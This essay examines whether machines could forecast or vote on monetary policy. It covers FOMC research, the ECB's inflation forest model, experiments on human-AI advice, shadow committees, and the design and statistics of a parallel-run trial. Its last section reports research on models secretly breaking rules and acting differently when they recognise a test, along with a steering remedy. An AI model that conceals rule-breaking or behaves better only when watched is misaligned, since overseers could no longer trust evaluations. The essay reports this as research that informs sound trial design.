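Committee members who see the same data still come to different conclusions. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) read FOMC transcripts from 1966 to 1990 and recorded by hand each participant's preferred policy and the reasons given for it. Participants differed mainly in how they thought monetary policy works. Those who believed that interest rates strongly affect output and jobs were more likely to argue for a cut to support output, while those who believed that rates mostly affect prices tended to argue for a rise to fight inflation. In a column on the transcripts, Dordal i Carreras, Coibion and Gorodnichenko add that these beliefs mattered more than disputes over data.

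Disagreement of this kind is useful by the formula above, because people who picture the economy differently are less likely to make the same mistake. Those who build a machine on one model of the economy have already chosen one of these pictures, perhaps without anybody noticing.

The transcripts also show why a committee may not use all of its members' disagreement. The chair had a special power to unite members and limit dissent, and members who dissented had noticeably less influence at later meetings. A machine that challenged the committee would have no career or reputation to protect, so it could disagree every time. Members might then learn to ignore it, much as they seem to have discounted their dissenting colleagues.

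Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested whether the FOMC's discussions contain information that isn't in public data. They started with a statistical model that forecasts the whole range of possible growth over the next four quarters from 123 economic and financial series. They then added measures taken from the FOMC's minutes, which the Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting. They fixed the measures, the period and the main tests before making any forecasts, to limit the temptation to keep trying until something worked.

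The most useful measure was an index of hidden dissent, meaning disagreement that members express in discussion but not in their votes. A program identified it after being trained on the language of formal dissents. Between the end of 2008 and early 2026, adding the index to the model reduced the forecasting loss, a penalty for misplaced forecast percentiles, by 4.1% overall and by 5.6% for the middle of the range. The gain was larger when the model also contained the staff forecast, although that comparison covers only 50 of the 70 quarters.

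The index mostly predicted whether growth would be higher or lower than the public data implied. Growth tended to be higher after unusually strong hidden disagreement and lower after weak disagreement. The index was less useful for predicting serious downturns. It improved the lower part of the forecast only when the model included both the public data and financial conditions, and then around the 20th and 25th percentiles, not at the 5th.

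The committee's own statements about risks did not improve the forecast. Neither did disagreement measured directly from the transcripts, which cover a shorter period. That is odd if the value comes from the discussion itself. Fed staff draft the minutes, so some of the information may come from how they summarise the meeting. The sample is also small, with 70 quarters from one country, and neighbouring results overlap because each forecast covers four quarters.

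Even so, the software in the study depends on a human committee, because it extracts a signal from the way people argue. If a machine replaced the committee, the software would have no arguments to analyze.

### How people did in 2021 and 2022

The human forecasting record looks worst for the inflation of 2021 and 2022. In December 2020 the median FOMC projection for PCE inflation in 2021 was 1.8%, and a year later the median projection for 2022 was 2.6%. Actual inflation was between 5.5% and 6% in both years, so the first projection was about four points too low and the second more than three.

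The Bank of England did no better. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following April, but inflation was 9% that April and reached 11.1% in October 2022. Much of that error came from the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which no committee could have predicted from the data in November. But even before the invasion, inflation was rising faster than the Bank had expected.

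A machine shouldn't get credit for beating these forecasts with hindsight. A fair comparison would need forecasts that a machine made in 2021 from the data available then.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that those of other central banks and outside forecasters had deteriorated similarly. He blamed the Bank's tools more than its people. The software was out of date, the main economic model had serious weaknesses, and staff spent much of their time keeping the system running. Staff also relied heavily on judgement to correct the model's results, which could hide its faults. Because each forecast started from the previous one, the Bank could be slow to notice that the economy had changed.

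Bernanke made twelve recommendations. He wanted the Bank to modernise its software and models, learn more systematically from its errors, and put less weight on one central forecast and more on scenarios of what could go wrong. The Bank has since published scenarios alongside its central forecast. Since November 2025 the minutes have included a short statement from each committee member, so outsiders can see more easily where members differ.

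Machine learning could help with several of the problems Bernanke found by collecting data, checking past errors and running many scenarios quickly. A staff tool could do all of this. His report gives little evidence that having people on the committee caused the Bank's problems.

### People who forecast with a machine

If a machine only advises, the result depends on what people do with the advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with the help of an LLM. One group used an assistant prompted to follow the methods of very good forecasters. A second group used one prompted to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

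Both assistants made people more accurate than the control group, by 24% to 28%. Surprisingly, the deliberately flawed assistant helped about as much as the good one. With one unusual question excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. People may have corrected some of the bad advice, or the model may have given reasonable numbers despite its instructions.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people usually follow advice more closely when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts in their work on US national security followed algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered as a result. Members of a rate-setting committee, who have usually spent decades forming their own views, might do the same.

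But experts can also copy a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced dropped from about 80% to 20%. The experiment shows that long experience gives only partial protection against bad advice, though reading scans is different from forecasting.

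*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and machines together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding the machine tended to help when people were better than it on their own, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the machine was better, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong times.

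The earlier formula can show a further problem for a committee. Suppose the twelve members, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, all receive the same machine forecast and each moves halfway towards it. The machine's typical error is 1, the same as each member's, and is unrelated to theirs.

Each member becomes more accurate, and the typical individual error falls from 1 to 0.71. But the members now share the machine's error, so the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the typical error of the committee's average rises from 0.52 to 0.56. Researchers who measured only individual accuracy would wrongly conclude that the advice had helped the committee.

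The harm comes from giving the machine too much weight. If the members moved only about a fifth of the way toward its forecast, the committee's error would fall to 0.46. Members could give a more accurate machine more weight. If its typical error were 0.6 instead of 1, the committee's error would fall to 0.40 even if everyone moved halfway. The right weight therefore depends on how accurate the machine is and how closely its errors resemble the members' errors. A central bank can't measure either unless it records what members thought before they saw the advice.

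Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether their assistants had made people's forecasts more alike and so made the group's average forecast less accurate. They found no consistent sign of this. However, each participant talked to the assistant separately, so the conversations could differ, while committee members would probably all read the same machine forecast in their briefing book. None of these experiments involved people who set interest rates.

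## Machine forecasts already used to prepare rate decisions

Since late 2022, ECB economists have used an inflation model in preparing rate decisions. It is the best-documented machine forecaster in use at a central bank. The model, a quantile regression forest, predicts inflation up to a year ahead and gives probabilities for a range of outcomes. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff use it to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and to judge the risk that inflation will turn out higher or lower than they expect.

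This makes it a staff tool, although some results reach members of the Governing Council, the ECB's rate-setting committee, identified as the model's. Philip Lane, a council member, showed charts based on the model in speeches in October 2024 and March 2025. The model's developers reproduce those charts in their slides (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2025), *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking*).

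### How the forest makes a forecast

A forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests. It might first separate months with wage growth above 3% from the rest, then split both groups by whether firms were planning to raise prices. The sorting stops before any group has fewer than ten months. To make a forecast, the program finds the group that matches the present month and looks up what inflation did after the months in that group.

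Suppose a group contains ten months, and inflation over the year after each month was 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.2% (invented figures). An ordinary random forest would keep only the average, 2.1%, while a quantile regression forest keeps all ten figures. Two of them are above 2.5%, so this tree puts the chance of inflation above 2.5% at 20%.

A single tree forecasts badly because it fits noise in the data, so the ECB's model combines 500 trees. *Density forecasts of inflation*, by Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, describes two random steps that make the trees differ. The program grows each tree on a random sample of past months, in which some months appear several times and others not at all, and at each split it can choose from only a random third of the indicators. The trees' errors cancel better when the trees are less alike, as the errors of committee members do.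 The program then pools the outcomes from all the trees, giving more weight to past months that often land in the same group as the present one.

The 60 indicators cover inflation expectations, costs such as wages and commodity prices, economic activity, and financial conditions. The developers chose them with standard economic theory in mind and added recent inflation, but they did not restrict which relations the program could find between these indicators and inflation.

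Economists can also work out how much each indicator contributed to a forecast, using a method from game theory called Shapley values. Suppose that high wage growth alone raises the forecast by 0.3 points, high price expectations alone raise it by 0.1, and the two together raise it by 0.6. Wages add 0.3 if counted first and 0.5 if counted second, so their contribution is the average, 0.4. By the same method, expectations contribute 0.2. In 2025, according to Arce and colleagues, wages and the prices that firms expected to charge contributed most to revisions to the projections of core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. This breakdown explains the forecast, but it doesn't show that wages caused the inflation or that a higher interest rate would have reduced it.

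### Twenty years of past forecasts

Lenza and colleagues backtested the model on the years 2002 to 2022, comparing its middle forecast with the official projections of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries). The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) in percentage points.

| Months ahead | All prices: forest | All prices: projections | Core: forest | Core: projections |
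|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The forest was about as accurate as the projections six months ahead, and also three months ahead for core inflation. At twelve months, the horizon that matters most for a rate decision, its errors were about a fifth larger. The paper calls the two comparable at short horizons, but for all prices at three months the forest's error was 23% larger.

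The forest also had an advantage in this comparison. According to the 2024 version of the paper, it used the data as they stood at the end of the period, while the official forecasters had only the figures available at the time. The advantage may be small, since the slides note that many of the indicators come out quickly and are never revised. The official forecasters, however, could allow for news that was not in the indicators, such as a planned tax rise or the invasion of Ukraine. The developers kept the standard settings for the number of trees and the share of indicators, which left them less room to choose settings that happened to work best.

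Results differed widely between periods, which the averages don't show. Lenza and colleagues also compared the forest with a combination of 500 linear models. The forest did worse during and after the financial crisis and better in the long spell of low inflation before the pandemic. Both had trouble with the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. Like any random forest, this one could not predict an inflation rate outside the range in its data. The developers fit a smooth curve to the outcomes, which gives some probability to rates outside that range, but the middle of the forecast stays inside it. In a separate test on French data, the forest's forecasts reacted more slowly to sharp changes than those of the French statistics office, and they could not match the office's estimates for the current month.

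The forest's forecasts moved closely with the staff's official projections. To test whether the two had more in common than the linear models could explain, the developers subtracted the linear forecast from each and compared the remainders. The correlation was about 0.4 at three and six months and 0.3 at nine and twelve. The developers conclude that the staff's judgement captures some of the same complicated patterns as the forest. But subtracting the same number from two forecasts makes the remainders look related, since any error in that number appears in both. If the three forecasts had unrelated errors of equal size, the correlation would be 0.5. The result is therefore weak evidence of shared insight, and the forest may add more to what the staff already know than the correlation suggests. Lenza and colleagues recommend using the model to complement existing methods, not replace them.

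A density forecast should also be calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% probability should happen about 20% of the time. The forest passed a calibration test for all prices over the whole period, but was less well calibrated for core inflation. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) explains how such a test can miss serious failures. A model that forecasts too low for some years and too high for others may appear well calibrated over the full period.

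Their alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one euro and bets against the model's stated probabilities every month. If those probabilities are right, the gambler makes no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%, however often somebody checks. Forecasts several months ahead need a stricter threshold. The gambler's winnings show whether the model went wrong and when.

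Grob and colleagues applied this to several types of inflation model for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The failures came in distinct episodes. One common family of linear models was far too confident during the US financial crisis and the euro area's post-pandemic inflation surge, while some very simple models were mostly well calibrated. The ECB's forest was not among the models tested, so its forecasts in such episodes still need a similar check.

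### The record for 2025

Live use avoids most of the problems of a backtest. Arce and colleagues compared the forest's forecasts of core inflation with the official projections for each quarter of 2025. They used the model's central band, from the 16th to the 84th percentile, which should contain the outcome 68% of the time. If the official projection lay near the bottom of the band or below it, the model's forecast implied that inflation would probably be higher than officially projected.

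It gave this signal for the second and fourth quarters, when the band lay mostly or entirely above the projection. Both times, core inflation then came in 20 basis points above the projection. In the other two quarters the projection was closer to the middle of the band, and the outcome was closer to the projection.

This result is encouraging but small. If inflation were equally likely to land above or below the projection, a useless model that gave two warnings would have a one-in-four chance of being right both times. The two misses the model caught were also of normal size, since the typical error of the core projection three months ahead was 0.22 points between 2002 and 2022.

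The band is even harder to judge from four quarters. Arce and colleagues say that it generally contained the outcome, but four hits out of four would be more typical of a band that was too wide than of a correct one. If the quarters were independent, a correct 68% band would contain all four outcomes only about 21% of the time (0.68⁴) and at least three about 62% of the time. A band wide enough to cover 90% of outcomes would contain all four about 66% of the time.

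The Eurosystem publishes projections once a quarter, while ECB staff update the forest several times. For the first quarter of 2025, they ran it on 17 October, 29 November and 28 January. The official projection used information up to 29 November, so only the November forecast can be compared fairly with it. The January forecast had two more months of data. The forest's band tended to narrow around the outcome as the quarter went on, but this mainly shows that forecasting gets easier with more data.

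The official projection isn't a fully independent benchmark either, because staff already use the forest to help produce the short-term forecast. When they accept its signal, they can move the projection towards it and close the gap, so the remaining gaps are cases where they didn't fully follow it. The forest was right in two such cases, which is a reason to give it somewhat more weight. But the comparison can't show how much the forest had already improved or worsened the projections. Like Woodford's indicators, a forecast that staff use well may have little visible effect in the record.

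Lenza and Paredes, two of the model's three developers, wrote this account with two others, and they chose the year and the measure. They refer readers to the 2025 journal version of *Density forecasts of inflation* for a real-time study of the risks between late 2022 and late 2024. That study covers nine quarters, and inflation was falling in most of them.

The published record for 2025 stops before the oil shock of 2026, which would be a more demanding test. The backtest gives some reason for caution, because Lenza and colleagues found that the forest was strongest at forecasting core inflation, and that energy and food prices affect overall inflation in a fairly linear way, which ordinary models handle at least as well. The model's data now include the surge of 2021 and 2022, so it can forecast high inflation, which it could not do before. But that is the only surge in the data, so the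 model may treat a new oil shock as a repeat even if wages and government support behave differently.

### Other forecasting tools

The ECB's other machine-learning forecasts are less established. Arce and colleagues say that staff have recently added the forest to their tools for estimating current GDP growth. But the article they cite for this, *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025), describes machine-learning methods for GDP as "still in an experimental phase" and keeps the older models as the main ones.

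*Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) addresses whether a rise in inflation will last, which central banks misjudged in 2021. Its neural network uses 122 US indicators to estimate the trend in inflation that best predicts the next year. In early 2021, this trend was already rising while professional forecasters expected inflation of 3% or less. Each estimate used only data from past months, but Montes-Galdón designed the model knowing how inflation had turned out. The model is research, and the paper doesn't present it as a tool in use.

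Official accounts from outside the ECB describe many tools but give few accuracy scores. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) reports that many central banks have obtained more accurate forecasts or faster analysis from machine learning. One example is the New York Fed's nowcast, which estimates GDP from a few common factors drawn from a broad set of economic series. The nowcast is closer to traditional statistics than to the ECB's forest, and it beat all four LLMs on GDP in the live comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Bank of England economists have used a neural network to divide services inflation into parts due to expectations, spare capacity, outside prices and inertia. Both models help people interpret the economy, so they are staff tools at most.

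Surveys make central banks' use of AI look more advanced than these cases do. In an autumn 2024 survey that BIS cites, only 5% of central banks said they did not discuss AI or machine learning for internal use, but discussing a tool does not mean basing forecasts on it. BIS also cites an older survey as evidence that most central banks already used AI and big data in areas including monetary policy, but the survey question covered only big data, which a bank can analyse without machine learning.

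### Tools that classify text

Much of what central banks call AI sorts documents and does not make forecasts. The Fed's LEX, for example, finds relevant passages in millions of files for bank supervisors, who have no part in setting rates. Other programs turn text into numbers that a forecaster can use. The BIS describes one that finds social media messages about prices, labels each as pointing to higher inflation, lower inflation or neither, and uses the daily balance as a measure of what people expect. A model like the ECB's could take such an index as another input, but someone still has to test whether it improves the forecast.

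The BIS has built language models for this kind of work. In *CB-LMs*, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) further trained two older language models, Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa, on 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches from central banks. They hid one word in each of 100 stock phrases, such as "Bretton Woods system". The retrained models correctly predicted about 90 of the missing words, compared with 53 for the original BERT and 60 for RoBERTa.

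Learning the jargon helped the models much less with a task closer to policy, classifying sentences from FOMC statements as hawkish, dovish or neutral. The researchers used 1,243 sentences labelled by experts, training the models on 80% of them and testing on the rest. The best retrained model agreed with the experts on about 84% of the test sentences, against 81% for the original RoBERTa, and retraining brought BERT no clear gain. Agreement may be lower on new statements. The FOMC repeats much of its wording from one meeting to the next, so a random split probably puts near-copies of some test sentences in the training data.

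A score of 84% measures agreement with experts about what a sentence conveys, not whether the FOMC was right or what it will do next. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that a central bank could use such a model to check how a text will come across before publishing it. Staff would then be using the model to explain a decision that people have already made. On longer, more complicated news articles, the largest general-purpose LLMs did better than the retrained models. But a central bank that runs its draft statement through an outside company's LLM has to trust that company with a text that could move markets, and it may get a different answer after the company updates the LLM.

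## Running a machine beside the committee

The ECB's inflation model has a record as a staff tool, but no central bank has published a comparable record for a machine that challenges the committee or votes. The obvious way to get one is a parallel run, in which the human committee decides as usual while the machine submits forecasts and a vote at every meeting, which are recorded but don't affect the decision. Because the outcomes haven't happened yet, they can't be in the machine's training data. The main difficulties are designing a trial that gives an informative result and waiting for that result.

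### What happens at each meeting

If the Fed wanted to test whether a machine should have a vote, it would have to specify that role in writing before the trial began, because each role needs a different comparison. To test a staff tool, the Fed would compare staff forecasts made with and without the machine's help. To test a replacement for the committee, it would have to start the machine at each meeting from the rate the machine chose at the previous one, not from the Fed's actual rate. A silent trial can measure how accurate a machine's advice is, but not whether committee members would use it well.

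The trial team then fixes the model version, the prompts, the list of data and the time the data feed closes. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so the team also fixes the number of runs and how to combine them. Any later change starts a new record. The two decisions that Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation missed in 2026 would therefore stay on the old version's record, and the corrected program would start with an empty one.

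The team runs the machine and seals its output before any of them has seen the staff forecast. To seal it, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit, and then release the file itself after the trial. They have to seal every run, including those with embarrassing results.

The sealed file contains a vote, the reasons for it, and density forecasts of inflation and unemployment under at least three paths for the policy rate, for example unchanged, one point higher within a year and one point lower. Central banks can produce such forecasts. The Reserve Bank of Australia (2023) told a review of its work that it uses forecasts under alternative rate paths internally and has sometimes shown them to its board, though it doesn't publish them. At most one path will come true, so the judges score the forecast whose path was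 closest to the actual one. They can't score the others, but the differences between the three forecasts show how large an effect the machine predicts from a rate change. Outsiders can then check whether the machine's vote follows from its forecasts and stated goals.

The trial compares the machine's forecasts with those of the staff, with market prices and with a simple benchmark, such as a forecast that inflation will stay where it is. It compares the machine's votes with the committee's, with the rate that futures prices imply and with a simple rule. All of these comparisons are necessary, because a machine that beats the simple rule but not the market offers the committee little that it couldn't get from market prices.

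The Fed also needs stopping rules. Otherwise the machine's supporters or opponents could end the trial after a year in which luck favored their side. The rules should say which result would justify giving the machine a vote, how far it may fall behind the staff before the trial ends, and what happens if the supplier withdraws the model or somebody leaks a file.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

A good scoring rule for density forecasts gives forecasters no reason to state a probability they don't believe. Take a single question, whether growth will be below zero. The forecaster states a probability q, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if growth turns out below zero and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

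p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability q equals the forecaster's true belief p. If the true belief is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and reporting 0% gives 0.30. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, adds up the penalties for several thresholds, so a near miss is penalized less than a wide one.

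*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) reproduces two forecasts from December 2007 that illustrate the rule. One is the average of a survey of professional forecasters. The other comes from the New York Fed, and its figures are approximate because the researchers had an AI model read them off a bar chart. The table merges the ranges from the survey's question about economic growth into four, and gives the score each forecast would get for an outcome in each range.

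| Growth | Survey: probability | New York Fed: probability | Survey: score | New York Fed: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 2.8% | 16.5% | 1.37 | 0.87 |
| 0 to 2% | 32.3% | 42.0% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 to 4% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Above 4% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 1.07 | 1.25 |

If growth was between 0 and 2%, for example, the survey's penalty is 0.028² for the 0% threshold, (1 − 0.351)² for the 2% threshold and (1 − 0.973)² for the 4% threshold. These come to 0.001, 0.421 and 0.001, for a total of 0.42.

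A US recession began that same month. On today's figures, output barely grew in 2008 as a whole and shrank by more than 2% over its four quarters, so the New York Fed's forecast scores better on either measure. But it would have scored much worse than the survey if growth had landed in the range to which the survey gave the highest probability. If a parallel run happens to cover only a few calm years, a machine whose forecast ranges are far too narrow can therefore outscore a sensible forecaster who allows for a recession.

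### Who decides which side was right

Votes are harder to score than forecasts. Suppose the machine votes for a quarter-point rise, the committee holds, and two years later inflation is 2.6% and unemployment 4.4%, with full employment at 4.2%. With equal weights in the loss function from earlier, the committee's loss is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. The machine's loss depends on what would have happened after a rise, which nobody observed. If a rise would have lowered inflation by 0.1 points and raised unemployment by 0.1 points (invented figures), the machine's loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, so its vote was better than the committee's.

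If the judges give unemployment three times the weight of inflation, the committee's loss is 0.48 and the machine's is 0.52, so the committee made the better decision. The committee also has the lower loss with equal weights if the rise would have lowered inflation by only 0.03 points. The bank therefore has to fix the weights, and the models that estimate the effect of a rate change, before the trial begins. The judges should come from outside the bank and shouldn't know which vote was the machine's. Even then they are comparing model estimates, because an effect of 0.1 points is too small to detect among ordinary forecasting errors of a point or more.

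Economists have been running this kind of trial with people for over fifty years. The monetarists Karl Brunner, Allan Meltzer and Anna Schwartz set up the Shadow Open Market Committee in 1973 because they thought the Fed was letting inflation get out of control. It met twice a year and published its own recommendation, usually a growth rate for the money supply.

Opinions of the Shadow Open Market Committee's record differ widely. Bordo and Levy (2024), both members, call its recommendations "wise" and its predictions "prescient" in *History of SOMC and Evolution of Monetary Policy*. Poole, Rasche and Wheelock (2013) tested a simplified version of the committee's advice in a model economy in *The Great Inflation*. Poole and Rasche are former members. In the model, slowing money growth gradually to a steady rate harmed output less than a sudden stop did.

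Christina Romer didn't think the simplified version represented the advice fairly. In *Comment on "The Great Inflation"* (2013), she compared the recommendations the committee had actually published between 1973 and 2001 with what the Fed did in the six months after each one. The recommendations varied widely, from less than 1% money growth a year to more than 9%, and they switched between three measures of money.

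Romer found that the shadow committee's advice was clearly better than the Fed's policy in 1976–1978, when it wanted money growth at times almost five percentage points lower than the Fed delivered, just before inflation took off again. But at four of its first five meetings, with inflation already high, it had wanted slightly faster money growth than the Fed's. In September 1982, near the end of a deep recession, it wanted growth ten points lower than actually followed. In 1985 and 1986, with inflation at about 2%, its recommendations were up to nine points below actual growth. Romer concluded that the committee's advice would have improved on the Fed's policy only for a short, though very important, period.

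She also objected that the model economy had no sudden shifts in the demand for money and a public that fully believed the announced policy, so a money rule was almost certain to do well in it. Bennett McCallum, another economist at the conference, replied that his own simulations of a similar rule had given good results. The two sides could settle little even with 28 years of published advice, which matters for anyone planning a parallel run. Romer could at least check the simplified rule against the record, because the committee had written down a number at almost every meeting.

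In *Probabilistic Interest Rate Setting with a Shadow Board* (2011), Henckel, Vahey and Wakerly describe how the nine economists on the Australian shadow board each divide 100 points among possible interest rates, according to how likely each rate is to be appropriate. They don't meet first, and the organisers average their answers with equal weights. In August 2011 the board put a 12% probability on a cut being appropriate. By the November round this had risen to more than 37%, and the Reserve Bank cut its rate a few days later. In the board's June 2026 report, *Inflation Persists while Economic Momentum Fades*, members put 60% on holding at 4.35%, 29% on a higher rate and 11% on a lower one.

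A machine in a parallel run should vote in probabilities, since a 51% preference for a rise is a much weaker disagreement than a 95% one. But the ranked probability score can't grade such votes, because nobody ever announces what the appropriate rate was. In February 2015 the Australian shadow board put 68% on a hold and 13% on a cut, and the Reserve Bank cut. One member wrote afterwards in The Conversation (*The RBA cut rates, we said it shouldn't. Here's why*) that the Reserve Bank had new forecasts of higher unemployment, and that the next jobs figures made the bank look prescient. He still thought the cut might overheat the housing market, and said it would take years to know whether it was the right call, "if ever".

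Some disagreements come from different goals or views of how the economy works, rather than from differences in skill. Neuenkirch and Siklos (2013), in *What's in a Second Opinion?*, found that the ECB's shadow committee was less averse to inflation than the ECB, while the Bank of England's shadow committee was more hawkish than the Bank. In Canada, Siklos and Neuenkirch (2014) found that the shadow council reacted more strongly than the central bank to gaps between actual and potential output. If a machine and a committee have different goals, a panel that judges which was right is choosing between those goals.

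No central bank has published a trial of a machine vote. Kazinnik and Sinclair's advance forecasts come closest, but their purpose is to predict what the Fed will do, not to advise it.

### Fifty-nine years

Only meetings at which the machine and the committee disagree can show which is better, and there are few of them. New Zealand's shadow board, run by the research institute NZIER, recommended a cut in May 2025, a pause in July and a cut in August, according to NZIER's *Majority of Shadow Board members recommend a 25 basis-point OCR cut* (2025). The central bank did the same each time. The two differed in October. Shadow board members' preferred rates for a year later centred on 2.50–2.75% (NZIER, 2025), but the central bank went to 2.50% straight away.

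Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation differed from the Fed on the direction of the rate at about one meeting in eleven. If a machine disagrees with the committee at one meeting in ten, eight meetings a year give 0.8 disagreements. To tell a machine that is right in a share p of them from a coin toss, the trial needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

disagreements. The 1.96 keeps the chance of mistaking a coin toss for a real difference at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For p = 0.7, the result is 47, of which the machine would have to win at least 31.

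| Machine right in | Disagreements needed | Years, disagreeing at 1 meeting in 10 | Years, disagreeing at 1 meeting in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 243 | 97 |
| 70% | 47 | 59 | 24 |
| 80% | 20 | 25 | 10 |

These figures are optimistic. They leave out the two years or so that must pass before anyone can judge the last disagreement. They also treat disagreements as independent, although a machine that recommends a rise in January will probably recommend one in March for the same reason. And they assume that the judges are always right. If the judges pick the correct side only 80% of the time, a machine that is right in 70% of disagreements will appear to be right in 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The trial then needs 134 disagreements, which would take almost 170 years.

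Checking the results every year and stopping at the first good one would make a false success much more likely. The betting method that Grob and colleagues used for density forecasts avoids this. At each disagreement, the bank bets 40% of its imaginary money on the machine at even odds, so the total is multiplied by 1.4 if the machine is right and by 0.6 if it is wrong. A machine that is right 70% of the time would need a little under 40 disagreements on average to turn one euro into 20, the same threshold as before. That would still take nearly half a century.

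Human committee members could not pass this test either. Governments appoint them without a record of 47 judged disagreements, and most leave long before they could collect that many. Because the test requires so many disagreements, there is reason to doubt anyone who claims that a three-year trial has proved a machine's votes better or worse than the committee's.

### Faster evidence

Running the same machine beside several committees would shorten the trial. Ten central banks would give eight disagreements a year, enough to reach the required 47 in about six years if the disagreements were independent. But oil shocks and pandemics hit many countries at once, and a machine that misjudges one in Canada will probably misjudge it in Sweden. If verdicts from the same year have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for averaging people's errors shows that eight disagreements carry as much information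 as 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/8), or about 2.6, independent ones. The trial would then take about 18 years, compared with 59 for a single committee.

Adding more machines would probably help less. *Decision synthesis in monetary policy* (2024) compared the US policy rates recommended by two statistical methods of combining forecasting models. The recommendations differed notably in some earlier periods but have been generally similar since 2014.

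The judges can also score more variables. Forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth at each of eight meetings give 24 scores a year for each horizon. But two-year forecasts from neighbouring meetings cover mostly the same period, and so are affected by most of the same surprises. Ten years contain only five separate two-year periods. Forecasts for the next quarter build up a record much faster, but they test an easier skill, and neither kind of forecast tests how well the machine would vote on interest rates.

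Archived crises are the only quick source of evidence on extreme conditions. The team can test a statistical model by replaying 2008 with the data vintages of the time. The same replay is a weaker test of an LLM, because its training text describes how 2008 ended. Less famous crises in small countries may have left fewer traces in that text, but the team would need a false-date test to confirm this.

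Nobody can have read about an invented crisis, and a team can run a thousand of them in a week. But an invented crisis has no real outcome, so the team has to take the correct answer from another model of the economy. Invented scenarios are best for finding faults. The team can raise inflation by a percentage point, change nothing else, and check whether the recommended rate goes up. They can also add a politician's demand that contains no economic news and check whether the rate wrongly moves, as it did in the simulated FOMC. A bad failure should rule a machine out at once, but a pass is much weaker evidence, because a machine can be consistent and still set the wrong rate.

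### Three ways to ruin the record

The most ordinary danger is that committee members see the machine's output. Suppose the machine would have been right in seven of ten disagreements, but members read its reasons and change their minds in four of those seven. The record then shows six disagreements with the machine right in three, so it appears no better than chance although it improved four decisions. Members who rely on it too much can hide its mistakes in the same way. The ECB's model already has this problem, because staff use it to prepare the projections it is compared with. Sealing the output until well after the decision solves this, provided that the people who run the machine don't also write the staff forecast. An LLM with access to the news can also contaminate the trial by reading members' speeches and repeating their views.

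Another problem is that suppliers replace their models. By the time GPT-5's first two-year forecasts can be checked, in the second half of 2027, a central bank would be unlikely to choose it. A bank can keep access to a model if it can store the files and run them on its own computers, but the model will still become outdated. The bank could instead put each new model through the same fixed procedure and treat the whole series as one machine, but the forecasting record would then be evidence about the procedure and only weak evidence about the newest model. Running the old and new versions side by side for a year would show how often they disagree, though not which is better. The bank can't use past meetings to establish how well the new version forecasts, because its training text may cover them.

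An LLM may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut such covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

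Hua, Qin and colleagues studied a remedy in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to write code in one style when it recognised a test and in another when it didn't. They then altered its internal calculations so that it used the second style during a test. A central bank could do this only with a model whose internal calculations it can access, which excludes most commercial models.

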